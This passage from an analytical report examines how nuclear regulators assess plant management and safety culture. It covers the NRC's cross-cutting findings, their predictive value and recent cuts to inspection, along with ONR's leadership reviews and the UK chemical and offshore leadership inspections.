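Inspectors had attached a cross-cutting aspect to about 80% of Green findings in each of those years. The team read too much into this steady rate when it took it as a sign that inspectors understood the programme and could identify cultural problems. Two inspectors could each label 80% of findings and still choose different labels for the same finding, and the team reported no test of whether inspectors agreed.

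In 15 years, inspectors used the label for a poor safety conscious work environment only three times, at Peach Bottom in 2007, Watts Bar in 2016 and Wolf Creek in 2017. Inspectors had missed this problem, among others, at Davis-Besse. The NRC relies mostly on workers' allegations for evidence of a poor work environment, and trained staff follow these up with interviews.

The team then asked whether plants in Column 1 with many labelled findings were more likely to get into trouble the next year. They were:

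| Labelled findings in one year | Share of Column 1 plants that moved to a worse column the next year |
|---|---|
| Human performance: 14 or more | 42% |
| Human performance: fewer than 14 | 18% |
| Finding and fixing problems: 6 or more | 43% |
| Finding and fixing problems: fewer than 6 | 17% |

The later review is the best evidence that inferring weak management from inspection findings can give early warning. It counted findings across a whole area, and plants with a high count were more than twice as likely to decline, a statistically significant association. The 2014 review probably reached a different result because it looked at declared issues, which depended on one aspect reaching four findings and on the opinion of the regional office.

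The signal is still weak for judging any single plant. The cut-offs of 14 and 6 were meant to pick out roughly the worst tenth of plants, so in a group of 100 Column 1 plants, about 10 would have a high human-performance count. Of those 10, 4 would decline the next year, as would about 16 of the other 90. The method would raise six false alarms and miss four-fifths of the plants that would decline.

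There is also a problem of circularity, because a plant moves to a worse column mainly on the basis of findings and indicators, and NRC inspectors produce the findings. If inspectors suspect that a plant is badly run, they may look harder and find more Green and White issues. The reviewers saw a hint of this in their data on reactive inspections, the extra visits that the NRC makes after an event. NRC managers have some discretion over when to send a team, and the reviewers suggested that knowing about a plant's cultural weaknesses might influence that decision.

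The labels may also add nothing to a plain count of findings. Inspectors label most findings, so a plant with many labelled findings usually has many findings overall. The published comparison does not show whether the labels predicted decline better than a plain count would have. If they did not, the NRC had learned that badly run plants have more small problems, which is useful to know but can be learned without diagnosing the cause.

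The counts are still useful, because a doubled risk is a good reason to send an extra inspector to a plant, though it is a poor reason to penalise the plant.

### Plants that declined after a warning

The statistics don't cover how the NRC responded to the warnings it had, so the team looked at the five sites that had reached Column 4 or an equivalent special process since 2006: Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim. In every case it reviewed, the team concluded that the NRC had contributed to the decline by failing to get the operator to deal with cultural weaknesses early.

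At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the method detected the problem. The NRC declared substantive cross-cutting issues there, and they stayed open for a long time. A later internal study found that the staff had followed the programme and used every option it gave them, without lasting improvement. The programme gave them too little leverage, since its strongest options were letters, meetings and requests.

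At Pilgrim in Massachusetts, the process failed at an earlier step. The NRC's regional office identified two themes but decided that neither justified declaring an issue, and the NRC later judged that the office had properly documented its reasons. The plant then failed to deal with two White performance indicators quickly enough and fell into Column 4. When inspectors finally examined its safety culture, they found several weaknesses that the operator had neither identified nor addressed.

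The NRC also passed up a chance to evaluate the culture itself at two of the five sites, Browns Ferry and Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. Both had declared issues in 2008 and were in Column 3, which allowed such an evaluation. Inspectors read the operators' analyses, agreed that they had identified the right cultural causes, and decided that no evaluation was necessary. But an operator can evidently describe its weaknesses accurately without correcting them. Both plants were back in Column 3 in 2010, and by 2011 Browns Ferry was in Column 4 and Fort Calhoun was under the special process for plants that are shut down with serious problems.

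Two other plants, which entered Column 3 in 2010 and 2012, did better. Neither had shown earlier signs of lasting cultural weakness. Inspectors were satisfied with the plants' analyses, and neither plant went beyond Column 2 in the following ten years. The earlier record therefore helped to separate plants with a deep problem from plants with a passing one, although a handful of cases chosen with hindsight can't show how reliably it does so.

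The NRC divides its oversight into seven areas of safety, called cornerstones. In a separate change in 2015, the commissioners made it harder for the NRC to step in by requiring three White results in the same cornerstone, rather than two, to put a plant in Column 3. The staff had analysed how the change would affect accident risk, but the 2023 team found no sign that they had considered its effect on the oversight of culture. In Column 2, inspectors could check that an operator had thought about culture, but had no procedure for evaluating it themselves.

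Inspection reports on Grand Gulf in Mississippi mentioned concerns about its safety culture as early as 2016. The plant also had enough human-performance findings to create a theme, though not a declared issue. It had three White results in one cornerstone within four years, but reached Column 3 only after a Yellow result in 2020. The team thought an earlier culture assessment might have prevented some of the later problems.

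The team recorded that some NRC staff and managers disagreed. They argued that the commissioners had deliberately moved the point at which all significant oversight begins, including any evaluation of culture, and that this was consistent with the 2004 order. They also pointed out that inspectors in Column 2 could already look for causes common to several White findings. Their reading of the order is reasonable, because the commissioners had tied the evaluation to a column and not to a number of White findings. But it does not resolve the practical problem at Grand Gulf, where the concerns were documented four years before the NRC could act on them in this way.

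The team rated the NRC's oversight of culture as highly effective in Column 4, mostly effective in Column 3 and only partially effective in Columns 1 and 2. The oversight therefore worked best after performance had already collapsed, when the NRC carried out its own full culture assessment. The team recommended better training for inspectors, permission to evaluate culture in Column 2 and a broader procedure for following up concerns. One version of that procedure was a culture assessment at every plant every two or three years, which would take an estimated 60 to 80 inspection hours. The commissioners, who had rejected that idea in 2004, would have had to approve it.

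Senior regional managers suggested raising cultural concerns with operators after the NRC's quarterly reviews, an approach that would take fewer resources than regular culture assessments. The NRC added guidance on such concerns to these reviews in October 2024, but it did not make regular culture assessments part of routine inspection.

### The commissioners disagree again

In June 2025 the staff proposed simplifying the programme so that inspectors would record only the broad area for each finding and no longer choose a specific aspect. In the invented plant with too few technicians, all five findings would be recorded as "human performance", along with any mistakes unrelated to staffing.

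The commissioners approved this by three votes to two, and the argument had changed little since 1998. Wright (2025), in *SECY-25-0045*, voted against because the programme, although he considered it too subjective, was the only part of the oversight process that captured anything about safety culture. He asked the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate culture. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, also voted against the change, because he valued the programme's early indications of declining performance.

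Nieh (2025) wrote in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* that the oversight process "was not designed to be a predictive program". He trusted the inspectors stationed at each plant to notice a decline and talk to managers about it. He also warned against looking for objective measures of culture, because the NRC had few behavioural science experts and saw no need for the effort without signs of trouble.

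Nieh is right about the original 1999 design, but the additions made after Davis-Besse were explicitly meant to prompt action before a serious decline. He cited the 2014 and 2020 reviews, which found that the programme was not achieving its purpose. He did not mention the 2023 review, which agreed with much of that criticism but also found that high counts were associated with doubled risk. By relying on inspectors' conversations with managers, he also brings back the informal judgement that the NRC had tried to replace. Staffing is also a practical difficulty. According to the NRC's self-assessment for 2025, seven of the offices for inspectors based at plants were less than 90% staffed that year, although staffing had improved.

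The commissioners' order of January 2026 also ended the rule that several White results could add up to Column 3. Crowell opposed this too. No plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015, which he took as a sign that the rule might be working. It could equally mean that the threshold was too high, and Grand Gulf is some evidence for that. Under the order, White findings that the operator identifies itself no longer count towards a plant's column. This change is easier to defend, because finding one's own serious problems is a habit of good management, and operators should not have a reason to keep quiet about them.

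### Fewer inspections and fewer findings

Two months later the commissioners approved a much larger change, the 38% cut in routine inspection. Under the staff's plan, routine inspection at a typical site with two reactors would fall from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Congress had told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and the president had ordered it in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens.

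The staff justified the cut with the industry's record since 2000. King reports that events with a raised risk of damage to the reactor core fell by about 60%. The number of unplanned reactor shutdowns roughly halved. White, Yellow and Red findings were about 70% less common after 2015 than before, and indicators in those colours were 86% less common. Some of the drop in findings came from changes to the security criteria. But the definition of a high-risk event stayed fairly constant, so the fall in those events is good evidence that the industry as a whole became safer.

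It is much weaker evidence about any particular plant, as King acknowledges. Routine inspection exists partly to catch an operator that is getting worse while the average improves. The Action Matrix currently does little to distinguish between plants. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says 90 of the 95 reactors ended 2025 in the top category and the other five in the second.

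The staff wanted to abolish the team inspection held every two years to examine how each operator finds and fixes problems. The procedure that covers these inspections had produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other, but only 12 were White and none of those came from the team inspections. Marzano (2026) objected in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*. He had voted less than five months earlier to drop the cross-cutting aspects, but now worried that so many simultaneous changes could turn a proactive process into a reactive one. The other commissioners partly agreed, and their March 2026 order kept the team inspection but reduced the team by two people and the frequency to once every three years.

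They were less receptive to his argument about engineering inspections. Marzano pointed out that these mostly produce Green findings because they look for equipment that is close to failing, and that the colour of the findings should not be used to judge their value. The staff had proposed a 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners changed this to one every three years, or about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 previously. The staff's plan also cut the time for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which had damaged Davis-Besse.

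The new screening rule may matter more than the lost hours to anyone trying to infer the quality of management. A problem now generally becomes a finding only if it has had an "actual impact", such as disturbing the reactor or putting safety equipment out of action. If it only reduces a safety margin, or could make equipment less reliable in future, it counts as minor. Operators must still correct minor problems, but inspectors don't count them towards a theme. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's note for operators, the stated aim is to make these decisions more objective and consistent.

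In the plant that is short of technicians, only the failed battery charger would clearly pass this test. The late valve tests, the pump's lost capacity and the skipped calculation would probably all be minor. That would leave one finding, which could have had any cause, instead of five that pointed to the same cause. The four lost findings were also the earlier warnings, made before anything had failed.

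In January the commissioners told the staff to reconsider the thresholds for a theme or propose another objective method. The NRC's revised manual chapter, issued on 14 May 2026, removed the threshold of six findings sharing one aspect and kept the totals of 20 and 12 findings. The table shows how much evidence each version of the rule required.

| Period | Findings in four quarters that create a theme | Smallest record that can lead to a declared issue |
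|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | 4 with one aspect | 4 in one year, plus concern at the regional office |
| 2015–2026 | 6 with one aspect, or 20 in human performance, or 12 in finding and fixing problems | 12 with one aspect over two years |
| Since May 2026 | 20 in human performance, or 12 in finding and fixing problems | 40 or 24 over two years |

These thresholds look far too high. In the 2023 review, plants with 14 findings in human performance or 6 in identifying and fixing problems were already among the worst tenth and had about twice the usual risk of decline. The NRC now requires 20 or 12 findings, respectively, before it declares an issue. It has also made findings harder to record, and its inspectors have fewer hours to look for them. The NRC declared no issues in either area between the 2015 change and the 2023 review, even though the rule was easier to meet then. Unless it lowers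 the thresholds, it will probably never declare one again.

The staff anticipated some of this. King lists among the disadvantages that fewer Green findings might affect cross-cutting issues and that less inspection might delay discovery of early signs of decline. At least one staff member formally disagreed with the new screening rule in a document that the NRC has not published.

There is still a fair case for the changes. Inspectors had spent a great deal of effort arguing over whether trivial problems were "more than minor" and which label to give them, and the labels had rarely led operators to act. Closing a warning system that produces no action loses little in the short run. A plant in Column 2 may even get slightly more attention than before, because the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) tells inspectors there how to follow up if they find a safety culture problem.

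But the NRC could have kept information on minor problems without treating them as violations worth publicising. Inspectors could have logged them only to decide where to look next. Marzano asked for something close to this when he approved the screening rule, on the understanding that public inspection reports would list where the operator had recorded each problem. This was meant to let later inspectors check that the problem had been fixed, and someone could still add up those entries.

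The staff plan to review the effects of the new system by December 2028. They will find it hard to repeat the 2023 comparison, because many plants may have too few findings to distinguish one plant from another, and the remaining findings will no longer have a specific cause attached.

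## How is management assessed directly at nuclear sites?

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites, assesses management without waiting for inspection findings to accumulate. Its inspectors note signs of good and bad leadership on ordinary visits, and specialists review those notes site by site. The NRC also has a thorough method for assessing a plant's safety culture directly, but reserves it for plants that have fallen to Column 4 of the Action Matrix, one step short of an ordered shutdown. The two regulators ask similar questions and differ mainly in when they ask them and what they do with the answers.

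### What ONR expects, and its legal basis

ONR judges management against four principles: leadership, capable organisation, decision-making and learning. Its *Methodology for undertaking Leadership and Management for Safety (LMfS) reviews* (2024) divides them into 14 categories and lists the outcomes an inspector looks for in each.

| Principle | Categories | Example of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
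| Leadership | Leaders' attributes, engagement with staff, management systems, governance | The board gets good information on nuclear safety and holds senior managers to account |
| Capable organisation | Structure and resources, core safety capability, organisational change, competence, knowledge | The operator does not slice a large reorganisation into small ones that attract less scrutiny |
| Decision-making | Decision processes, challenge, safety indicators | Managers take the cautious course when they are uncertain, and can show that they did |
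| Learning | Learning culture, learning processes | Managers understand why a problem exists before they change anything |

An inspector can't confirm most of these by reading a procedure, so they belong on the upper rungs of the ladder of evidence. They are also imprecise enough that two inspectors could watch the same board meeting and disagree about whether the directors challenged anyone, and ONR sets no pass mark to settle it.

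Parliament has never written safety culture into law, so ONR's *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025) relies on the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and on the standard conditions of a nuclear site licence. Condition 17 is the most useful, because it requires management systems that give due priority to safety. Condition 36 requires enough money and staff. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews of the safety case, which ONR expects to cover culture. Condition 12 restricts work that may affect safety to suitably qualified and experienced people. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety leadership*, also cites condition 10, on training, which ONR takes to include training in leadership.

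In 1998, the NRC's staff thought they would have to write new regulations before they could enforce a standard of management performance. ONR already had a condition about management systems, so it could start asking questions without new regulations. But the condition's phrase "due priority" is broad, and a manager who communicates badly has not obviously breached the condition.

### How a review works

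ONR's main tool is a review of leadership and management for safety. One of ONR's heads of regulation decides which licensees to review, and a specialist inspector carries out each review in three phases.

1. **Gathering sources.** The inspector puts together a pack of documents. Some come from the licensee, such as incident reports, safety indicators, culture surveys and reports by its internal regulator (a team inside the company that checks the rest of it). Others come from ONR, including inspection records, notes of meetings and earlier reviews. Much of this material comes from work that had nothing to do with management.
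2. **Coding.** The inspector reads the pack several times, gives each relevant passage a short label and sorts the labelled passages into the 14 categories. ONR tells inspectors to notice what recurs and to look for evidence against their own ideas. They then write an account of the licensee's strengths and underlying problems under each principle.
3. **Debate.** At a meeting lasting between half a day and a day, the inspector presents this account to the site inspectors, the head of regulation and other specialists who know the site. They challenge it, add to it and propose changes to the annual inspection plan.

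A review is therefore mostly a new reading of evidence that ONR already holds, so it takes little extra work. It can also reveal connections that nobody had noticed. For example, an electrical inspector may have recorded a late test in March, a colleague may have heard in June that the company wouldn't fill a vacancy, and the board's papers for September may show a cut in the maintenance budget. Each is minor, and without a review they might never be considered together.

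A review can't pick up anything that wasn't recorded, which is a drawback. The people at the meeting may also have written many of the records in the pack, so they would partly be checking their own impressions. ONR allows a single inspector to do the coding, and its method doesn't include independent coding of the same pack by a second person. The head of the specialism observes a sample of meetings to check their quality, but that doesn't show whether a different inspector would have reached the same view.

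### Nine warning flags

Reviews depend on inspectors recording what they see, and the warning flags are ONR's way of getting them to do it. ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors*, last updated in June 2026, describes nine:

- complacency after a run of good results
- decisions that put output, schedule or cost ahead of safety
- a poor relationship with regulators, whether hostile or too friendly
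- drift away from rules and good practice
- reluctance to compare notes with other organisations
- changes made without enough planning or consultation
- failure to learn from audits, incidents and near misses
- leaders who are rarely seen on site or leave poor behaviour unchallenged
- staff who take little part in safety or feel it is someone else's job

Any inspector can record a flag, including one who came to inspect security or a crane. For example, an inspector might notice that managers say nothing when they see a rule broken, or that a company with "integrity" among its official values has hidden safety information. Inspectors also record good signs under the same headings, for balance. From time to time, the site inspector or a specialist sorts the entries, looks for trends and for departments that differ from the rest, and seeks other evidence before deciding what to do. ONR stresses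 that a single observation means little and that the flags are not a full assessment of culture.

Unlike the NRC's cross-cutting aspects, an ONR warning flag doesn't have to be tied to an inspection finding. If a crew tests a valve late and the valve works, the late test would probably count as a minor problem under the NRC's new screening rule, and nobody would tally it. An ONR inspector can still record that the supervisor didn't seem to care about the delay.

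ONR took the flags from descriptions of organisations that had suffered serious accidents and events. They are sensible places to look, but plenty of organisations that never have an accident probably show some of them too, so an inspector can't use a flag to judge how likely trouble is. The flag about regulators applies both to licensees that repeatedly argue over findings and to those that accept every recommendation without question. ONR reasonably wants licensees to examine the evidence and give a considered reply. But the inspector is then judging how the company treats inspectors, and a company that argues because it is right may look much like one that is being obstructive. ONR does acknowledge that its own behaviour affects the relationship.

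### Asking people directly

If there are signs of a problem in the records, specialists can carry out a targeted assessment on site. ONR's *Methods for assessing culture and diagnosing organisational problems* (2024) gives them four sources: interviews, focus groups of six to twelve people, observation and documents. As a rough guide, a skilled inspector may need 16 interviews or eight focus groups, and should carry on until new ones add nothing. Inspectors choose whom to invite, because people who don't volunteer often have the most useful things to say.

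Inspectors can use ONR's safety leadership guide as a framework for assessing leaders. It covers five kinds of behaviour: speaking about safety, acting safely, maintaining standards, engaging others and recognising good practice. Inspectors look at how often and how consistently leaders at every level do these things. They may ask, for example, whether a manager explains a decision in which safety and cost conflicted, or admits to personal mistakes. ONR tells them not to use the list as a checklist or a scoring system. According to Shaw's (2022) paper, also titled *Safety leadership*, ONR tried the guide out at one operator before publishing it in April 2022, when leadership had become a regulatory priority.

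Shaw (2021), in *Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods*, describes how ONR assessed another aspect of culture twice at the same site. Shaw, an ONR inspector, doesn't name the operator. In 2018 a team tried to find out why people there kept breaking safety rules. Participants agreed that managers put the work programme first and safety second, and most participants were actively disengaged. The operator then worked on both problems. ONR went back in late 2020. This time the team included one of the operator's staff, and the inspectors had taken three days of training in research methods. They held separate focus groups for five sets of people, from front-line workers to middle managers, interviewed managers by video and watched work on two shifts.

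The team concluded that workers now saw managers as more committed to safety in all six ways it examined. People's sense of fairness had not noticeably improved, and participants still called workers "blue hats" and managers "white hats", after the helmets they wore. ONR could not have learned this from counting equipment faults.

The evidence of improvement is weaker. ONR used more rigorous methods in 2020 than in 2018, so part of the difference could come from the method. Pandemic restrictions reduced attendance at some focus groups, and the inspectors suspected that they had stopped a little too soon. Shaw also gives no before-and-after figures for rule-breaking, which was the reason for the work.

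### From a remark to a judgement

Suppose an inspector interviews maintenance technicians at a British nuclear site. One says: "If a test's going to slip, you put in a new date and it comes back approved by dinner time. Nobody rings to ask why any more. My supervisor would stop a job if I asked him to. But the board outside the planning office counts jobs finished, so that's what people look at."

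The inspector could turn this into a judgement as follows:

1. The inspector writes down the exact words, with the speaker's role but not their name, and puts a personal reaction ("approval sounds automatic") in a separate note.
2. The inspector gives the passage three codes: "approval without questions", "supervisor backs stopping work" and "output on display". The code about the supervisor is favourable and stays in.
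3. The codes go under different categories. Automatic approval belongs with decision processes, the supervisor's support with leadership, and the board with safety indicators, since it shows what managers have chosen to measure.
4. The inspector looks for evidence that would confirm or contradict the remark. Of the last 40 postponement forms, an engineer approved 34 on the day they arrived, and 29 of those give no reason for thinking the delay safe. At two planning meetings, managers ask how many jobs are finished and never mention postponed tests. On the other side, the engineer refused a postponement in May, and operators in the control room describe nothing similar.
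5. The inspector writes the conclusion: "In maintenance, staff usually postpone safety tests without anyone weighing the risk, and they take this as a sign that output matters more. Immediate supervisors do not appear to be the source. We found no sign of the same habit in operations."
6. The inspector recommends an inspection of postponed tests and asks the site's directors how they know that the delays are safe. If the forms show that the site has broken a licence condition, ONR can deal with that separately.

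The main evidence is the 40 forms, which another inspector could check. The remark was still useful because it gave the inspector a reason to pull the forms and an idea of how staff interpret them. The coding is the most subjective step, since a colleague might have labelled the same passage "workload" and recommended an inspection of staffing.

### Checking the operator's own assessment

According to Shaw, ONR does not normally carry out a full culture assessment, because the operator has prime responsibility for safety. ONR expects operators to assess themselves, and the June 2025 guide sets out how inspectors should judge whether operators have done this properly.

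ONR expects at least one comprehensive self-assessment every five years, an independent one every ten, and a shorter check, such as a brief survey, every year. The comprehensive assessments should combine a survey with interviews, observation or other qualitative work. Independent assessors should come from a different culture, since people find it hard to see assumptions they share. Inspectors also check whether senior managers presented the results to the workforce and whether the resulting actions deal with causes, not just symptoms.

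ONR commissioned a survey for this purpose, the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory. All 17 organisations then operating on Britain's licensed sites helped develop it. Inspectors encourage operators to use it but are not allowed to require it. None of this shows whether such surveys predict safety.

This arrangement keeps responsibility with the operator, as the law requires, and costs ONR much less than doing the assessments itself. Some of the minimums look lenient. ONR considers a response rate above 30% adequate when an operator surveys its whole workforce, which could miss the views of more than two-thirds of the staff. ONR warns against relying on volunteers for interviews, and the same concern applies to a survey that staff can ignore. Ten years is also a long time between independent assessments, since Browns Ferry and Fort Calhoun in the United States went from Column 3 to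 the most serious forms of oversight in about three years.

### What ONR can do with the answer

A review is mainly meant to shape the inspection plan. ONR can add an inspection, drop one or send a specialist to look at governance or leadership. It can also use the review when it sets a site's attention level, which determines how closely it supervises the licensee. In an example that ONR gives its inspectors, weak commitment among senior leaders helps to put a licensee into "enhanced" attention, and a new culture assessment later helps ONR decide whether the licensee can return to "routine". An opinion about management can therefore lead to closer supervision even when nobody has proved a breach.

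A review can't lead to a penalty by itself. To take enforcement action, ONR needs a breach of a licence condition or another legal duty, although poor management will sometimes leave evidence of one. Shaw explains that if inspectors find something during a culture assessment that may call for formal enforcement, they stop the research and switch to the normal enforcement process. This gives staff some reason to speak openly, though they still know that the person questioning them has legal powers.

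ONR also tells inspectors who have collected warning flags not to call a licensee's culture good or poor. Instead, they should describe possible threats, give examples and ask the leaders how they know that their culture supports safe operation. Managers may well listen better to this than to a verdict, but a complacent board could leave the meeting without realising how worried the regulator is.

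With these limits, ONR avoids the strongest objection to the plans that the NRC rejected in 1998, which was that judgements of management were too easy to contest to support a penalty. If ONR misjudges a licensee, it mostly wastes inspection time. But a licensee under enhanced attention loses time too, and it has no score or published standard it can use to dispute the decision.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission publishes ratings for each nuclear power plant in a set of safety areas. One area is the management system, which includes safety culture. The commission also requires plant operators to assess their own safety culture at least every five years. Outsiders can see a Canadian plant's rating change and ask why, which they can't do with an ONR review. But a rating such as "satisfactory" covers the whole management system, so it doesn't show whether the safety culture was better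 or worse than the organisational structure.

### The NRC's assessment under procedure 95003

The NRC goes further than ONR normally does and, under inspection procedure 95003, does its own assessment of a whole plant's culture once the plant has reached Column 4. By then the operator should have commissioned a third-party assessment, and the NRC's team uses it to decide which departments and traits of a healthy culture need the most attention.

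A senior safety culture assessor leads a team of assessors who have completed the NRC's specialist training. Under NRC guidance issued in April 2025, they first ask for investigations of the failures that prompted the assessment, minutes of a year's management meetings, budget plans, the basis for managers' pay, and a sample of staff appraisals with the names removed. They look for signs of what the company rewards. Staff will probably have noticed if the written policy puts safety first but appraisals mention only deadlines.

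The assessors then randomly select interviewees from the staff lists. They aim for about 20% of workers and supervisors in the departments closest to the failures and 10% elsewhere, plus every department head and all the managers above them. In a hypothetical plant with 150 people in maintenance, where the failures occurred, and 550 in other departments, that comes to about 85 workers and supervisors. Focus groups last 90 to 120 minutes. If a manager comes to a workers' group, the assessor asks the manager to leave and offers a separate meeting.

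The team also watches people work. If observation is the main source of evidence on a trait, the assessors should see at least 25 activities in a week, using a checklist of no more than 15 items. They might count how often supervisors mention schedules in a meeting and how often they mention safety. Before relying on the checklist, they watch several activities together, compare their results and resolve any differences. They can also examine a past event in detail. The NRC does not survey the workforce, which the commissioners ruled out in 2004, but its assessors can examine the operator's surveys.

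At least two assessors have to examine each trait separately, using at least two methods between them. The NRC treats a conclusion as valid if different methods agree and as reliable if different assessors agree. The hypothetical technician's remark would count only if it fitted with another assessor's findings and with another kind of evidence. Assessors disregard dislike of one manager's style and count low morale only if it contributes significantly to a weak safety culture.

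Three patterns cause the most concern:

- Senior managers behave in ways that clearly conflict with any of the traits.
- One critical department, such as maintenance or operations, is weak in several traits.
- Most departments show some weakness in several traits.

If consistent evidence supports one of these, the team records how the weakness contributed to the plant's failures. This helps diagnose what went wrong rather than produce a score.

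These rules are stricter than ONR's for its reviews, because they make it hard for one inspector's impression to become a finding. But they don't prevent bias from an expectation the whole team shares. Everyone on the team knows that the plant is in Column 4, and people who look for cultural causes at a failing plant will probably find some. Agreement between methods also doesn't establish that a weakness caused the failures. To learn how much knowing a plant's record influences assessors, the NRC would at least need to use the same method at some sound plants, which it doesn't do routinely.

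### Five plants that did not fall back

McKenna reports that five plants had a culture assessment under the revised procedure between 2006 and the March 2023 review, and that none had returned to Column 3 or 4. The review team took this as a sign that the process had helped operators find and fix their underlying problems. The individual cases provide some support for this. At one plant, the NRC team's concerns led the operator to analyse all its cultural weaknesses together, which it might not have done unprompted. The operator concluded that its managers had not focused adequately on safety culture.

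But five plants are too few to show that the assessments worked. Suppose that, without a culture assessment, one in five plants leaving Column 4 would fall back. The chance that none of the five would do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even if the relapse rate were 45%, that chance would still be about 5%.

Things other than the assessment could also have prevented a relapse at these plants. An operator in Column 4 faces a long inspection, makes written commitments to the NRC, and has strong reasons to spend money on repairs and replace weak managers. Plants also enter Column 4 at their worst, so some improvement was likely anyway.

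A relapse was also less likely to be recorded after the NRC raised the threshold for Column 3 in 2015. Two of the five sites that reached Column 4 or its equivalent had little time to relapse, because Fort Calhoun closed permanently in 2016 and Pilgrim in 2019.

The closest thing to a comparison group is the two Column 3 plants that recovered and stayed out of serious trouble for a decade without a full NRC culture assessment. Lasting recovery is therefore possible without one, but these plants had less serious problems to begin with, so their recovery doesn't show that the assessments were useless. The NRC is unlikely to get better evidence soon, because every US reactor ended 2025 in Column 1 or 2.

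## What do offshore, chemical, rail and aviation regulators do?

ONR writes its judgements of management in prose and uses them mainly to decide where to inspect next. Regulators in other dangerous industries ask managers similar questions, but several also rate the answers on a scale. British inspectors can score the leaders of a chemical company from 10 to 60. Rail inspectors place a company's practices at one of five levels, and aviation inspectors judge whether each part of an airline's safety management system works or only exists.

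A scale lets a regulator compare companies, and lets a company see what it must do to reach the next level. But it is only useful if inspectors mean roughly the same thing by "good".

### Questioning the leaders of chemical companies

After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, industry, unions and regulators agreed on eight principles of safety leadership. These include having at least one board member who understands major hazards, providing enough resources to control them and monitoring whether the controls work.

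HSE and Britain's environment agencies jointly enforce the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations at sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. In 2019 they turned the principles into a guide for inspectors, the COMAH Competent Authorities' *Inspecting Major Hazard Leadership and Investigating Leadership Failures in Major Accidents*. Inspectors interview managing directors, country managers and board members, often at the company's British headquarters. Technical and safety specialists are not expected to attend, because the inspectors want to assess the company's "controlling minds". The inspectors also consult employees and check whether the leaders they meet have the power to make significant changes.

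The inspectors choose from a list of questions in the COMAH Competent Authorities' *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* (2022), for example:

- Have there been cuts in maintenance or staffing, and how did senior leaders assess them?
- How do leaders make sure that incentive schemes don't undermine the control of major hazards?
- How do they know that the most important protections are working?
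- What do they do to help bad news travel up the company?

Inspectors look for evidence that supports the answers they are given. A director should be able to talk through a possible major accident and explain the layers of protection against it. Good leaders also pick random safety actions marked as complete and check that the work was done.

At the invented plant with the growing maintenance backlog, an inspector using this list would put the staffing question to the people at head office who had refused to replace the technicians.

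The team then gives the company a score, where lower is better. The table shows two of the four things the team considers, along with the first published results.

| Score | Rating | Leadership principles in use | Senior leaders' competence in major hazards | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Strong assurance | Goes beyond them | Excellent | 7% |
| 20 | Good assurance | All | Most leaders can demonstrate it | 29% |
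| 30 | Some assurance | Most | At least one leader can demonstrate it | 36% |
| 40 | Limited assurance | Some, with limited evidence | Limited | 21% |
| 50 | Poor assurance | Little evidence of any | Poor | 7% |
| 60 | No assurance | No evidence of any | Insufficient | 0% |

The results come from the COMAH Strategic Forum's *Process Safety Leadership* (2023), a joint report by industry, regulators and unions on the first 19 inspections, which began in 2021. The percentages fit 14 ratings better than 19, so some inspections may have shared a rating or produced none. If there were 14 ratings, four companies scored 40 or worse. Inspectors give priority to companies that have known problems or that they want more assurance about, so the results don't show that more than a quarter of the industry is badly led.

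The middle of the scale is easiest to apply because an inspector can find out whether one director or most of them can explain the company's hazards. The line between "limited" and "poor" competence is much vaguer. The team also decides which principles to concentrate on. It examined the board's involvement and competence in 16 of the 19 inspections but learning from other companies in only five, so two companies with the same score may have been assessed on different principles.

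Leaders can also prepare for these interviews, because inspectors send the relevant questions in advance. The COMAH Strategic Forum found that leaders who had attended safety leadership training responded to the questions more effectively, but the training may have improved their interview skills rather than their leadership. Reports of site visits, budget decisions and conversations with staff are harder to rehearse, so a sensible inspector would give them more weight.

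The score is advisory. The COMAH Competent Authorities acknowledge that no specific legal provision requires good leadership, although they consider it implicit in health and safety law. If a company scores 40 or worse, inspectors review their plans for it and consider whether it has broken a particular rule. In the first round, inspectors served the company with the lowest rating with three improvement notices (legal orders to correct a breach). The notices concerned an inadequate safety management system, poor identification of the training needs of people who managed major hazards, and the lack of a comprehensive system for controlling those hazards.

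The notice about training comes fairly close to enforcing a standard of management competency, which the NRC's staff thought in 1998 was unlikely to succeed. The inspectors could issue it without proving that anyone was a bad manager, because COMAH already requires companies to identify these training needs.

### The offshore inspections

HSE warned the offshore oil and gas industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating. The following year, industry bodies and regulators agreed on a version of the Buncefield principles for offshore companies, according to the law firm CMS's *Looking back to move forward*. HSE then inspected 13 production operators between January 2022 and May 2024 to see how they had responded, and carried out one more inspection in October 2024.

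HSE asked much the same questions offshore as onshore. Step Change in Safety's *COMAH*, a page from the offshore industry's safety body, lists the leadership tool as one that HSE inspectors use on offshore assets. But HSE did not score or rank the companies, according to SAFTENG's *Process Safety Leadership Assessment (UK’s HSE Energy Division)*, a summary of the regulator's report. HSE used a single core team to keep the inspections consistent. This is a reasonable way to reduce differences between inspectors, but it doesn't show whether another team would have reached the same conclusions.

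HSE published its findings in February 2025. Companies generally understood why leadership mattered, and some were doing it well. HSE (2025) also described three problems across the industry:

- Companies still struggled with cumulative risk, meaning the combined effect of many separate weaknesses.
- They were prepared to let the barriers against major accidents deteriorate further rather than fix them.
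- Cuts in staff had reduced skills, knowledge and competence.

The first problem resembles the build-up of small faults that the NRC's thresholds can miss. An inspector who talks to senior managers can at least ask whether anyone has considered the faults' combined effect. The second problem requires judging attitudes. A maintenance backlog shows that barriers are in poor condition, but inspectors need interviews and records of decisions to learn that managers have come to accept this.

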